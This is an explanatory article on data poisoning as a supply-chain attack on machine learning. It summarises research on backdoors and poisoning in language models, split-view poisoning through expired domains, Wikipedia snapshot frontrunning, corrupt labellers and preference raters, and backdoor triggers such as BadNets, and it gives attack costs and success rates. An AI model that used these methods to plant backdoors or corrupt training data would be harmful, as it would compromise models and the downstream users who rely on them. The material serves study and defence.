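# Data Poisoning as a Supply-Chain Attack on Machine Learning, and Why It Is Rarely Disclosed

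## What is data poisoning, and why is it called a supply-chain attack?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds, alters or relabels some of the training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Poisoning is a supply-chain attack when the corruption happens upstream, in data that the model's builder gets from someone else, such as a public image collection, a crawl of the web or a batch of labels from a contractor. Data poisoning is a topic in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them.

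### Training data, labels and models

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training rather than by hand. The builder of a spam filter, for example, labels several thousand emails "spam" or "legitimate". These labeled emails are the training data. A training algorithm compares the function's answers with the labels and adjusts the parameters to bring the answers closer to the labels. Training minimizes the loss, which measures the remaining error. The builder then tests the model on examples not used in training and deploys it.

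All of this assumes that the training data resemble the data the model will process in use. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, begins with this assumption, which a poisoner deliberately violates.

Large models usually learn in two stages. The first, pre-training, is long and uses broad data. A language model needs no human labels at this stage because it learns to predict the next word, which is already in the text. The second, fine-tuning, is much shorter and prepares the model for a particular use, such as answering customers' questions. Many organisations download a pre-trained model and do only the fine-tuning themselves.

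Pre-training takes more data than anyone could read. A model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to an estimate cited in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Developers therefore scrape text from many sources they don't control.

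### What the attacker controls, and what the attacker wants

A data poisoner controls some of the training data but not the training code, the model's design or its final parameters. Vassilev and colleagues use a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks by someone who directly controls the model and its parameters. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of backdoors in AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks), makes the same distinction. One of its attackers poses as a data provider and supplies poisoned records, while another acts as a model provider and releases pre-trained parameters that already contain the backdoor. Cinà and colleagues define data poisoning more broadly, to include cases in which a user hands the whole training job to a dishonest third party.

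The attacker has even less control in a clean-label attack, where every planted example carries a label that looks correct to a human, often because somebody else does the labelling. For instance, anyone can submit files to the platforms that collect malicious software, but antivirus tools label them. Attackers also differ in how much they know. Researchers often assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the training data and the model in full. An attacker who knows less can collect similar data, train a substitute model, design the poison against the substitute and hope that it also works on the real model.

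An attacker may only want to make the model perform worse. Taxonomies call this availability poisoning, because a model that performs badly enough is unusable. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) reports that adding 3% poisoned data could raise a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 23%, even when the defender first removed outliers. Two image datasets resisted attack under the same sort of defence, so the damage depends heavily on the data. Availability poisoning is fairly easy to notice because the model's scores on ordinary tests fall.

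Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on a few inputs the attacker chose in advance. For example, it could make an antivirus model classify one particular malicious program as safe. The model works as before on other inputs, and a general accuracy test is unlikely to include the targeted ones.

A backdoor is more flexible. The attacker plants training examples that share a trigger (a word, a sticker, a pattern of pixels) and a chosen label, and the model learns to connect them. The model then gives that label to any later input with the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a road-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a special sticker on them. However, the attacker needs access to both the training data and, later, the finished model's inputs, where the trigger has to appear.

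### The formal statement

Let D be the clean training data and P the set of poisoned examples. Each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its label. Write f(x; θ) for the answer of a model with parameters θ, and L for the loss that compares this answer with the label. The builder, who cannot tell D from P, trains on both:

> θ(P) = the θ that minimises Σ L(f(x; θ), y), summed over all (x, y) in D ∪ P

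The attacker has a loss of their own, A, which is small when the finished model does what the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is:

> choose P so that A(θ(P)) is as small as possible, subject to |P| ≤ ε · |D ∪ P|

Here ε is the largest poisoning rate the attacker can achieve. If ε = 0.001 and there are a million training examples, P can contain up to a thousand of them. In the film-review experiment, ε was about 0.03.

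The goals differ only in A. For availability poisoning, A is the model's ordinary loss on clean test examples with the sign reversed, so the attacker gains when the model errs. For targeted poisoning, A is the loss on the chosen inputs, measured against the labels the attacker wants. For a backdoor, A is the sum of the loss on inputs with the trigger, measured against the attacker's label, and the loss on clean inputs, measured against the true labels. The clean-input loss is included to keep the backdoor hidden. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) likewise requires a backdoor in a large language model (LLM) to have a high success rate when the trigger is present and to leave behaviour and capabilities unchanged when it is absent.

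Researchers call this a bilevel problem because one minimisation is nested inside the other. The attacker can influence θ only through the data, and would have to train a whole model on a candidate P to learn exactly how good it is. For a large neural network that takes far too much computation, so attackers approximate, or skip the optimisation and follow a simple recipe. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, the attacker picks a random share of the training images, alters each too slightly for a human to notice, and relabels them all as the target class. This attacker replaces examples instead of adding them, so D stands for the unaltered examples.

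The limit on P can also be a fixed number of examples rather than a fraction of the training data. Someone who plants pages on the web controls a certain number of documents, however large the rest of the crawl is. The attacker in the language model study just mentioned therefore gets a fixed number of examples.

### From spam filters to a supply chain

The first targets were spam filters. At a conference at MIT in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning filter could find words that would get a spam message past another. This was evasion, an attack on a finished model that leaves its training data unchanged. The same year, Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and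 from 94% to 84% in another.

Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues fed fake network traffic to a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. That date is debatable, because the Dalhousie test had already altered training messages. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues padded spam with long runs of words from ordinary mail. A filter trained on these messages learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate email.

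The filters learned from whatever arrived, and anybody could send something, so none of these attackers needed a supply chain. In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used optimisation to find the most damaging training point to plant against a then-standard kind of classifier. By 2017 neural networks had become so expensive to train that users paid cloud companies to train them or downloaded pre-trained models, and Gu and colleagues put the "machine learning model supply chain" in the title of their paper.

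### One image, from a web page to a hospital

In a hypothetical supply-chain attack, someone posts photographs on a web page, each with a small mark in one corner and a caption that names the wrong object. A research group crawls the web and publishes a dataset of several million captioned images, including these. A company trains a general image-recognition model on the dataset and offers it for free download. The model learns edges, textures and shapes, and it may also learn to respond to the mark. A maker of medical software downloads the model, fine-tunes it on a few thousand genuine scans, and sells the product to a hospital.

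Everyone after the first step has acted in good faith, and the medical company's own data are clean. Whether the poison survives depends on how the company fine-tunes the model. Cinà and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a pre-trained model has a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which turns those numbers into an answer. Fine-tuning replaces the classifier and leaves the extractor unchanged. If the extractor has learned to respond to the mark, that response reaches the hospital, although the wrong answer it produces there may not be the one the attacker intended. Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor in a model for American road signs still did damage after the model was retrained on Swedish ones. The hospital example is an illustration, and no experiment cited here tested it.

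CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compares shared datasets, pre-trained models and programming tools to a public well, because contamination at the source can reach every product that draws on it. A real case, though one without a known attacker, illustrates how far contamination can spread. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that LAION-5B underlay the image generator Stable Diffusion and many derived generators, which nobody could list in full.

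Not everyone classifies data poisoning as a supply-chain attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US research programme on hidden backdoors, treats the AI supply chain as everything from the raw data to the working model, and poisoning as an attack on it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, reserves the term "supply chain attack" for the distribution of compromised models and other files, and lists data poisoning separately. The broader usage makes more sense because builders obtain datasets from suppliers just as they obtain code. However, it does not cover every case of poisoning, since an employee can corrupt the labels of a company's own private data without involving a supplier.

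### How it differs from an attack on software

Attackers also exploit the supply chain of ordinary software. Early in 2026, a compromised dependency in the build system of LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting programs to language models, let attackers publish a backdoored release that stole cloud credentials. Engineers have established remedies for this kind of attack. Releases have version numbers, so users can check whether they have the bad one and go back to an earlier one. A digital signature ties a release to its publisher. Anyone with the source code can compare two versions line by line, find the malicious code and write a patch to remove it.

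Little of this carries over to a model that has learned from bad data. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, an expert can work out what code does by reading it, but nobody can infer a model's behaviour by inspecting its trained parameters. A signature or a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file) still proves that a download matches what the publisher released, but it gives no assurance about the training data. Because training runs are not exactly repeatable, an outsider cannot retrain the model and compare hashes to check which data it learned from. A web source can also change without a new version number to warn its users. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS can freeze a dataset in a known state, which helps with tracing but does not remove any poisoned data already in it.

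A poisoned model also can't be fixed by patching a line of code, because the influence of a poisoned example is spread over many parameters and mixed with what the model learned from everything else. The thorough fix is to remove the bad examples and retrain, either from scratch or from a state saved before the model was trained on them. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing parameters to cancel the influence of particular records, but Vassilev and colleagues note that these offer weaker guarantees. Both approaches require knowing which examples were bad. The makers of every derived model then need to make the same repair, if they hear about the problem.

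### Neighbouring problems

Several other problems have similar names or arrive by the same routes, including malicious code in model files. In February 2024, researchers disclosed that about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, carried code that would run on any machine that loaded them. This is a supply-chain attack, but it targets the computer, and the model's training data may be sound. A scanner can search the file for the hostile code as it would in any other program.

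Prompt injection targets a model that has already been trained. Language models receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide a command in an email or web page that the model reads during a task. The model may obey the command, but its parameters do not change, so later conversations are unaffected unless the hostile text appears in them too.

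False documents in a retrieval system are harder to distinguish from data poisoning, partly because researchers call them poisoning too. Such a system searches a store of documents for material relevant to a question and passes the results to the model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* classifies one such attack, PoisonedRAG, as data poisoning and reports a success rate above 90% with five planted documents per question. But the model isn't trained on these documents, so deleting them from the store ends the attack, whereas deleting a document after training doesn't remove its effect on the model. The same false web page can be used in both attacks if a system retrieves it today and a crawler collects it for training next month.

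Bad data can also get in by accident, through careless labelling, a faulty sensor or a web crawl that picks up rubbish. It may have the same effect on the model as poisoning and need the same repair, but Vassilev and colleagues leave it out of their taxonomy because there is no adversary. As far as anyone knows, the LAION-5B material also got in by accident. The difference is intent, and a wrong label alone doesn't show whether somebody planted it or made a mistake.

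## Where can an attacker get into the data?

An attacker can get into training data wherever the model's builder accepts something from outside: a web page, a dataset, a label, a rating, or text written by another model. Some routes require only a free account on a website, while others require a job at a labelling company. In the final report of the US programme on hidden backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that it is impractical for any single organisation to vet its outside data and models fully.

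| Entry point | What the attacker needs | Cost | Check that could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled web pages | A website, or the ability to comment on other people's | Hosting or automated posting | Spam and quality filters |
| Datasets made of web links | Expired domains that the dataset still lists | About $60 a year for 0.01% of a large dataset | Comparing each file with a hash of the original |
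| Periodic snapshots | The ability to edit, and good timing | Almost nothing | Reviewing recent edits before release |
| Dataset hubs and mirrors | A maintainer's account, or a name like that of a known dataset | A break-in, or almost nothing | Comparing the file with an independent copy |
| Labelling | A labelling job, or influence over someone who has one | Time or a bribe | A second label from another person |
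| User feedback and submitted samples | Ordinary user accounts | Low per item | Looking for accounts that act together |
| Preference ratings | A rating job or user accounts | Time or a bribe | Comparing raters with one another |
| Synthetic data | Influence over the generating model or its source text | Depends on the route | Testing the model and its sources |

Researchers have measured the first three routes. The other rows follow from how the pipelines work, and their costs are rough judgements.

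### Pages collected by a crawler

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages, is the source of most text in several open training datasets. Anyone with a website can publish text that a crawler may save, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, says that an attacker may use search engine optimisation to steer crawlers towards manipulated pages. However, the attacker doesn't know which pages the crawler will save, or which saved pages will be kept when the data is cleaned before training.

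Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for an attacker who owns no website and posts comments on other people's. They split the route into three steps and multiplied the probabilities:

> P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)
>
> = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

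The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They worked on saved copies to avoid harming live sites, and replaced existing comments with short questions and answers. Most of these survived conversion to plain text. Filtering removed far more than conversion did. Only 28.8% of the pages passed rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the pages that were left passed a quality classifier.

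The 0.13% figure is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, one of the open datasets (0.067%). In the language model study described earlier, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. To get that many into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated commenting.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because it counts every page with detected comments as open to the attacker, although some sites require an account and moderators may delete the comment before a crawler arrives. It could be too low because most of the failures are pages without comments, which an attacker could skip. On pages with comments, about 4% of the planted text gets through. Advertisements did not work because their content does not appear in the text that the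 crawler's tools extract.

The filters did not single out the poison, since 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived, close to the 7.2% for pages with ordinary ones. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers, reports a similar weakness in filtering. One of these tools, Poison Fountain, serves crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers found made-up facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public pipeline for cleaning code, compared with 95.0% of real code.

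Zhang and colleagues also tested "tarpits", programs that trap a crawler in endless generated pages. Some output from these tools has already reached Common Crawl. One trivial formatting change raised the share of tarpit text that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. The filters check whether a document looks like normal text or code, so they remove badly formed poison but miss errors in well-formed text.

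### Split-view poisoning

Curators of large image datasets usually download the images to build the dataset but release only captions, web addresses and descriptive data, according to *How do data owners say no?* (2025), a study of consent in web-scraped datasets. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download the images again. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage curators from distributing the images.

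Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit the gap between these two downloads. The holder of a domain name only rents it, and if they stop paying, someone else can register it and control what the old image addresses return. The dataset's list stays the same, but later users receive different images from the ones the curator saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

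The attacker cannot control the captions or add links, but doesn't need to guess which pages a crawler will visit, because the curator has published the list. Timing also matters little, since everyone who downloads the dataset while the attacker holds the domain will receive the attacker's files from it.

The researchers studied ten datasets, three of celebrity faces and seven of captioned images. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked whether a registrar was selling each expired domain, and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000 by buying the domains with the most images per dollar.

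| Dataset | Links (millions) | Images on expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 (at least) | Exact image hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | No |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the warning |
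| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added after the warning |
| CC-3M | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the warning |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | No |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Already present |
| PubFig | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Already present |

In these figures, the controllable share ranges from 0.01% to 0.61%, though the paper elsewhere gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79%. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release in August 2022 an attacker could already have controlled 0.1% of it for less than $1,000.

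The best-known figure from the study is $60, at the domain prices of July 2023. For a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs, the arithmetic is:

> 0.01% of 400,000,000 = 40,000 pairs
>
> $60 ÷ 40,000 = $0.0015, or 0.15 cents per pair

This is the yearly price of the domains, not including the cost of making the poisoned images or running a server. The price is low because one abandoned website may have hosted thousands of the listed images.

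Earlier experiments on captioned images had let the attacker write the captions as well, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether controlling only the images was enough. They altered their own copy of the LAION-400M dataset and used it to train a model that matches images with text. For each of ten labels, they chose 1,000 captions containing the label and replaced their images with one unrelated picture, so that the model would give the picture that label. This worked for 60% of the targets. A second attack tried to make the safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion flag harmless pictures as indecent, and succeeded for 90% of them. A thousand images are 0.00025% of the dataset, but they needed suitable captions, so the researchers allowed up to $1,000 per attack for buying domains.

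The researchers also checked whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. They bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests, returning an error instead of an image so that no dataset changed. They counted a download only when one internet address requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains, and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a conference talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini said the purchased domains had given the team control of 0.01% of each dataset.

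They found no sign that anyone had used the attack before them. In CC-3M, one domain had both a new owner and different images, but the owner was a speculator showing advertisements. A search of LAION-400M found nothing suspicious, although about 175 million of its images had changed measurably within months of its release. Most such changes come from resizing or re-encoding, so a changed image is weak evidence of an attack.

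The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so exposes no new kind of flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those checks. The reviewers have a point about novelty, but the attack was practical because the checks were missing.

### Frontrunning poisoning

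An attacker can edit a Wikipedia article, but other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site, so dataset builders download the regular snapshots it provides of the whole encyclopedia. If a malicious edit is present when the snapshot program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it moments later. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this timing "frontrunning poisoning."

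The attack depends on predictable snapshots. In 2022 the program copied the English Wikipedia twice a month, on published dates, and worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. Using 18 months of edit history, they also found that editors took more than an hour to make about 32% of reversions.

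For each article, the edit has to arrive before the snapshot and survive until then. The estimate averages over all articles:

> share poisoned = average of [1 if the edit is in time, otherwise 0] × [probability that nobody has undone it yet]

The earlier an attacker edits an article before the snapshot, the more time editors have to undo the change, but an edit made too late may miss the snapshot. The researchers estimated that an attacker who best balanced these risks could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They calculated this from past records and made no edits themselves.

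The estimate is also an unrealistic forecast of what one attacker would achieve. An attacker who tried to edit millions of articles would run into edit limits and account blocks, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also chose the best timing with hindsight. The estimate is more informative about a small attack, since an attacker who cares about a few articles could try each of them several times.

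Of 35 non-English Wikipedia editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict. Multilingual models also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

The most useful check is to hold a snapshot for a day and apply trusted corrections before releasing it. This would remove most bad edits, since the edit history suggests that editors undo about half of them within five minutes and 90% within a day. It would be less effective for articles with few regular readers, or for edits that look correct to a human.

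### What became of the exposed datasets

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets before publishing. Six now come with hashes of the original images. The researchers also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. They warned Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and its researchers acknowledged the weakness. The paper reports no change to the snapshots.

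The repair is only partial. Checking the hashes is optional, and many users have a reason to skip it, since a strict check also discards images that have changed harmlessly. Falcon RefinedWeb, MMC4-FF and OBELISC were all released without hashes, even after the first version of the paper appeared.

LAION-5B contains the three largest datasets in the table. Its maintainers later withdrew it for an unrelated reason, the discovery of child sexual abuse material described earlier, and 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* covered its return after a clean-up. The clean-up removed links to illegal images, but the domains behind the remaining links can still expire.

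Nobody appears to have published a new count of purchasable domains in these datasets since 2023, but evidence from the wider web suggests that expired domains are still plentiful. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) describes an Old Dominion University study which found that about 65% of a sample of 27.3 million archived web addresses were dead in 2023. The study, *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2026), also found that domain lookups failed for 30% of 7 million domains.

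TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* cites a count by the security company Infoblox of roughly 65,000 expired domains re-registered every day in the first half of 2026. The buyers it describes wanted the domains' existing visitors and reputation, and the article doesn't discuss training data. Still, a buyer could acquire part of an image dataset without knowing it.

The format that makes split-view poisoning possible is also still in use. According to *How do data owners say no?*, CommonPool, a more recent collection of links and captions, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. An expired domain may therefore affect several datasets at once.

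### Dataset hubs and mirrors

Many builders download complete datasets from a hub, such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, or from a mirror (a copy that someone else hosts). An attacker who can replace the file there can alter its captions and labels as well as its images.

*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) describes how attackers have gained this kind of access to shared software. In 2018 someone stole the password of the developer of SSH Decorator, a programming library, and made the library send out its users' secret keys. Another library, Event-Stream, was getting two million downloads a week when its tired maintainer handed it to a volunteer, who promptly added code to steal Bitcoin. Other attackers upload a malicious package under a name that resembles a popular one and wait for users to mistype. Lohn counts at least 40 instances of this on the main site for Python code between 2017 and 2020,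 and one attacker got more than half a million downloads.

All of these attacks involved code. Datasets on a hub also depend on accounts and names, so similar methods could work on them, but Lohn's examples aren't evidence of how often anyone has tried. Using a misleading name would take almost no effort, far less than breaking into a well-protected account.

A hash helps here only if it comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. Someone who has taken over a maintainer's account can replace the dataset and publish a matching hash beside it. Because their defences assume an honest maintainer, Carlini and colleagues also suggest a public log of dataset contents, in which a changed version would stand out.

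Hashes only help if users check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had image hashes before the 2023 study, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one could verify them. Compromised data may also spread through a dataset's subsets. LAION-Aesthetics, for instance, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en, and someone who downloads the smaller dataset may never look at the larger one.

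### Hired labellers and insiders

People who label data can directly change what the model learns as the right answer. Lohn gives the example of a data collector who works for a foreign intelligence agency and renames a picture of a fighter jet "passenger jet". The collector needs no technical skill, but an outside attacker would have to get a labelling job or pay somebody who has one.

Companies often manage this work through annotation platforms. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the resulting labels depend on the instructions, the pool of annotators and the rule for settling disagreements. These are also the places to look for a dishonest labeller. Suppose that 1% of annotators are corrupt and always give the same false label. With one annotator per item, about 1% of the items they see will be wrong. With three annotators chosen at random and a majority vote, two of the three must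 be corrupt:

> 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

Triple labelling reduces the error about 33-fold in this example but triples the labelling bill. The calculation fails if corrupt annotators can choose the same items, or if the person who settles disagreements is corrupt.

An employee who manages the pipeline may be able to poison the data without changing any labels. Cesarano and Monperrus note that editing a routing rule, which decides where incoming data go, can alter the make-up of a training set without any change to the sources or the training code. An insider could use such a rule to let in a bad source or leave out a good one. A second employee who has to approve changes might notice, as might anyone who compares the dataset before and after the edit.

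### User feedback and submitted samples

Some systems keep learning from the people who use them. Cesarano and Monperrus describe pipelines that record users' requests, the model's answers and the users' reactions, then use these records for training. A reaction may be an explicit rating or an indirect signal, such as how much a user edits an answer or whether they abandon the session. An attacker can produce all of these with an ordinary account.

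Using more accounts gives an attacker more influence but also makes detection more likely. A builder can limit how much any one account contributes and look for groups of accounts that give similar feedback at similar times. The attacker's main difficulty is that users usually can't see which conversations the builder selects for training.

Attackers can use submitted samples in much the same way. A security company can't refuse files from strangers, because those files are how it learns about new malicious software. Its labelling tools offer little protection against the clean-label attacks described earlier, because a harmless file designed to distort the model still gets a correct label.

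### Preference ratings

Developers of language models also ask people which of two answers they prefer, and use many such comparisons to adjust the model towards the preferred kind of answer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The raters may be contractors or ordinary users, so an attacker needs the same access as for labelling or feedback. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which poisoned data affected this kind of training.

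A bad rating is harder to recognise than a bad label. If someone labels a fighter jet as a passenger jet, a second annotator can see that the label is wrong. But two honest people may disagree about which of two answers is more helpful, so a builder who removed every unusual rating would also remove legitimate opinions. Comparing raters on the same questions can reveal someone who constantly disagrees with the others, but it is less likely to reveal someone who rates most questions normally but is dishonest on one subject.

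### Synthetic data

Builders increasingly train on text written by other models. They may ask a model to generate new examples or to rewrite web pages in a cleaner form. An attacker can try to influence the generating model, for instance by poisoning its training data, or can plant text in the pages it rewrites. Planting text requires only the ability to post on the web.

Testing the generating model might reveal an obvious fault, but a model can also pass on traits through examples that seem unrelated to them. Rewriting the source text doesn't reliably clean it either. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from unnatural poison, such as strings meant to make a model produce nonsense, but preserved roughly two-thirds of planted false claims. Those claims survived because they were part of the text's meaning, which a good rewrite keeps.

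## How can a few altered examples change what a model learns?

Suppose a bank's fraud filter scores each payment and puts its threshold midway between the average scores of the two classes. In the training data, the legitimate payments score 1, 2 and 3 and the fraudulent ones 7, 8 and 9. The averages are 2 and 8, so the filter blocks anything above 5. An attacker then gets one more record into the data, with a score of 14 and the label "legitimate":

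> legitimate average = (1 + 2 + 3 + 14) ÷ 4 = 5
>
> threshold = (5 + 8) ÷ 2 = 6.5

A fraudulent payment that scores 6 now passes. The filter still classifies all six original records correctly, so testing it on those records would not reveal the change.

The planted record has a large influence because its score is extreme. A record at 7 with the same false label would have moved the threshold only to 5.625. The influence also shrinks as the number of legitimate records grows. With 3,000 of them averaging 2, the record at 14 would move the threshold by only 0.002. If a model is trained on a large dataset, an attacker with only a few examples has to exploit something other than an average to change it.

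### Label flipping

In label flipping, the simplest kind of poisoning, the attacker changes labels and leaves the rest of the data alone. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested it on two standard collections of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits (MNIST) and one of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They took 8,000 images from each collection, gave 5%, 10% or 20% of them a random wrong label, and trained three simple kinds of classifier on all 8,000.

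With 20% of the labels wrong, logistic regression's accuracy on digits fell from 90% to 83%. The accuracy of a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%, which could be chance with 2,000 test images. Random errors partly cancel out, so the attacker needs many of them, and any serious damage shows up in ordinary tests.

An attacker who wants to change a model's answer for one particular input can choose more carefully which labels to change. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who can change only labels and doesn't know how the victim trains the model. It computes upper and lower bounds on how many labels the attacker must change.

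### Searching for the most damaging point

In 2012 Biggio and colleagues let the attacker choose the content of the planted example too. They attacked the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a boundary that has the widest possible margin. Examples on the correct side and far from the boundary do not affect its position. A well-placed poisoned example can therefore move the boundary even when most of the clean data lie far from it.

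The attacker needs a separate set of examples, called a validation set, to measure the damage. Let x_c be the planted point and y_k the true label of validation example x_k, written as +1 or −1. If f is the output of the SVM after training on the poisoned data, the attacker's problem is:

> choose x_c to maximise Σ max(0, 1 − y_k · f(x_k)), summed over the validation examples

Each term in the sum is zero when the SVM classifies the example correctly by a sufficient margin, and grows as the output moves towards the wrong side. The attacker starts by copying a real example and flipping the copy's label. They calculate how moving this point slightly would change the boundary, then move it a short step in the direction that increases the sum fastest. The attacker updates the SVM after each step and keeps moving the point in this way until the sum barely increases.

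This is a manageable case of the nested problem described earlier. An SVM's solution usually changes smoothly as one training point moves, so the attacker can calculate how the solution will change instead of training a new model for each candidate point. The search may stop at a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

Biggio and colleagues tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the individual runs they show, one planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the effect of randomly flipping one label. Starting from a 7 labeled "1", the search straightened the bottom of the digit until it looked more like a 1. Repeated runs with more planted images confirmed the trend, but the results varied widely because the datasets were small. The attacker also knew all the training data, which the researchers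 call generally unrealistic.

This method takes too much computation on deep neural networks, and *MetaPoison* (2020) notes that some researchers had concluded these networks resisted poisoning better than other models. Most attackers instead used shortcuts that exploit how networks represent their inputs.

### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor's trigger is absent from the clean training data, so the clean examples don't weaken its effect. In one test by Gu and colleagues, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit. That corner is dark in normal images, so no clean image pairs the bright pixel with a label other than the attacker's.

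The researchers tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on normal digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of the digits with the pixel. In a related attack, the network's first layer contained filters that responded specifically to the trigger. The researchers report success when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, a large share compared with later attacks.

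Their road-sign test used 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the model misclassified 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a model trained on clean data. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

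With the bomb as the trigger, accuracy on normal speed-limit signs fell from 88% to 76%, so a builder who checked each class separately, rather than only the average, might have become suspicious.

When Gu and colleagues retrained the model on Swedish signs, as mentioned earlier, they used only clean images and replaced only the layers that produce the answer. The table shows how much of the backdoor survived:

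| Swedish model | Accuracy on normal signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Built on an honest American model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Built on a backdoored American model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The same, with the backdoor strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The trigger made the Swedish model less accurate, but the attacker couldn't reliably choose which wrong answer it gave. The paper's better-known claim of a 25% drop in accuracy comes from the strengthened version, for which the researchers multiplied certain weights in the American model by 20, something a data poisoner can't do. Even in the basic experiments, the attacker ran the training and sometimes changed its settings.

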